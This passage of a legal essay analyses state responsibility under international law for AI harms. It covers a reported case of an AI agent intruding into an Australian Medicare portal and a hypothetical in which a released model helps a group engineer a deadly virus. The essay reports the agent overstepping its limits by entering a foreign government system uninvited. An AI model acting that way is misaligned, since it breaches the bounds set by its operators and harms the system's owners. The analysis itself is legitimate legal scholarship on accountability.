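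Under the *Tallinn Manual*, which she follows, a cyber operation can violate sovereignty by infringing a state's territorial integrity or by interfering with or usurping an inherently governmental function. An operation infringes territorial integrity if it causes physical damage or makes computers on the state's territory stop working. The Medicare agent did no damage, and the portal kept running. Publishing health statistics may not be an inherently governmental function, and the agent does not seem to have hindered it. Lawfare's article describes copying data, or inserting data without affecting how a system works, as an unsettled category, and this is almost exactly what the agent did.

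The sovereignty claim fails regardless of intent, because OpenAI's conduct is not attributable to the United States. The obligation to respect sovereignty binds states, as Just Security assumes when it writes that states may not use AI agents to undermine one another's sovereignty.

Intent would matter if an American government department, for example, had been running the agent for its own research. The question would then be whether a state can violate another's sovereignty by accident. Van Benthem raises this problem with a similar example, in which a state uses an AI model for its defence and the model mounts an operation against another state without the people who deployed it knowing.

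Requiring intent has some merit. A government whose software accidentally enters a foreign server has not tried to exercise power there, and without that requirement governments would often accuse each other over faults. But a state could give an AI agent a broad goal, avoid asking how the agent would pursue it, and then deny having intended the result. Intent would also be difficult to prove. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) points out that even developers may not understand how these systems work, which makes rules based on a person's state of mind hard to apply. Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (2026) examines the parallel question of whether the ban on force depends on subjective or objective responsibility.

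The articles on state responsibility do not generally require intent; whether it is needed depends on the particular rule. For sovereignty, it is probably more workable not to require intent and to exclude trivial faults by setting a threshold of effects. Under that approach, the imagined government agent might still not have violated Australia's sovereignty, since it would have broken nothing.

### A hypothetical pandemic

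This case is hypothetical. A private company in state A trains a model. A government laboratory in A tests it and warns the responsible ministry that the model gives people with ordinary scientific training real help in making a dangerous virus, and that an outbreak could kill millions. The laboratory recommends a filter that would block most of this help at little cost. The ministry does nothing and tells no other government. The company then offers the model online without the filter, and a group in state B uses it to make a virus that kills five million people in sixty countries.

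The group's crime and the company's decision to release the model are not attributable to A. But the laboratory and the ministry are organs of A, so their silence is attributable to A, and A knew what the laboratory wrote in its warning.

The harm was clearly significant, and a virus clearly crosses borders physically. It is uncertain whether the Prevention Articles cover A's part, because a criminal's choice comes between the model and the deaths. Claimants would do better to pursue A under the customary environmental rule. The Articles apply much more easily to B, where the group made the virus. The Biological Weapons Convention also obliges its parties to prohibit and prevent the making of such weapons on their territory, so B would have to explain how the group escaped notice.

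The warning satisfies the objective test of foreseeability because it described the kind of harm and its scale. It may not establish the knowledge required by *Corfu Channel*, because A had not heard of the group, but a court might well infer the rest from such a specific warning.

A has almost no defence on due diligence, because it ignored both the warning and a cheap remedy. If A had required the filter and the group had found a way round it, A would probably have met its duty, however many people had died.

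If the environmental duty applies, A also owed notice, because its own assessment had confirmed the risk. Once the outbreak began, A should have cut off the group's access and given the company's records to B and to health authorities, who would want to see the model's suggestions. There appears to be no violation of sovereignty, because no state released the virus.

Compensation would be harder to win than a finding of breach. The claimants might prove from the company's records that the model helped, but they would also need to show that the filter would have stopped the group. Bosnia lost its claim for compensation over Srebrenica on a similar point.

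People in A could also rely on the right to life. Their case would resemble that of the families who lived beside the Istanbul rubbish tip, because officials in both places had a specific written warning and a practical remedy.

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose first that there was *no warning*. If A's laboratory had tested the model competently and found nothing alarming, A would probably have complied with its duty, because a state is not responsible for harm that no informed observer could have foreseen. If A had never tested the model, the claim would depend on the missing assessment. Published results for similar models might show that A ought to have known of the danger. The *Corfu Channel* claim and the claim that A should have given notice of a risk it had not confirmed would both fail in either situation.

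With *openly released weights*, A's only real opportunity to act was before publication. The cheap filter would no longer help much, because users who hold the weights can often remove safeguards. A would have had to stop the company from publishing or require it to make the model less capable in biology, and both measures are more burdensome than a filter. A could argue that they were disproportionate, but that would hardly excuse doing nothing after such a warning. The claimants would also find it harder to prove their case without company records of what the group asked.

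If the developer were *state-run*, such as a ministry's own laboratory, training and releasing the model would be A's own acts. Mondaq's *Cyber Operations, Artificial Intelligence And The Law Of State Responsibility* explains that Article 4 of the articles on state responsibility attributes the conduct of state organs to the state. The claimants would not need to prove a failure of regulation, and A could not plead limited control over a private firm. The murders would still not be attributable to A, because the group did not act on its behalf. Whether releasing the model violated the victim states' sovereignty would be a new question, and it would involve van Benthem's problem of intent.

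### The cases compared

The markings below are judgements about a claim against the host state, which is the United States in the first case and A in the others. The "no warning" column assumes that A never tested the model.

| Element | Medicare intrusion | Pandemic after a warning | No warning | Open weights | State-run developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's conduct attributable to the host | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Met |
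| Significant harm | Not met | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| "Physical consequences" under the Prevention Articles | Not met | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Actual knowledge (*Corfu Channel*) | Not met | Doubtful | Not met | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Reason to know (environmental rule) | Doubtful | Met | Doubtful | Met | Met |
| Lack of diligence beforehand | Doubtful | Met | Doubtful | Met | Met |
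| Failure to give notice that the state owed | Doubtful | Met | Not met | Met | Met |
| Violation of sovereignty | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Doubtful |
| Causal link, for compensation | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The Medicare claim is weaker partly because the gravity of the harm affects both whether the duty arises and how much care it requires. The harm from an agent reading health statistics is not grave enough to help a claimant much on either point.

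But greater harm alone would not have been enough for Australia to prove its case. If the same agent had crashed an ambulance dispatch system in June and twenty people had died, Australia could have proved significant harm, and perhaps a violation of sovereignty if the conduct were attributable to the United States. It would still have struggled to show that American officials knew, or should have known, what OpenAI's agents were doing, because the public warnings came later.

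The pandemic claim, by contrast, depends heavily on one document, the laboratory's warning. If the warning is in evidence, A has to explain why it ignored its own experts. The five million deaths alone would prove how much harm the model helped to cause, but not that A had been careless.

The publicity since June therefore helps Australia more with a future claim than with this one. If another American agent broke into an Australian system in 2027, Australia could show much more easily that the danger was foreseeable, because the United States would already know about the Medicare case, the Hugging Face case and its own agencies' guidance. But the claim would still fail for lack of significant harm if the agent again took only statistics and file names.
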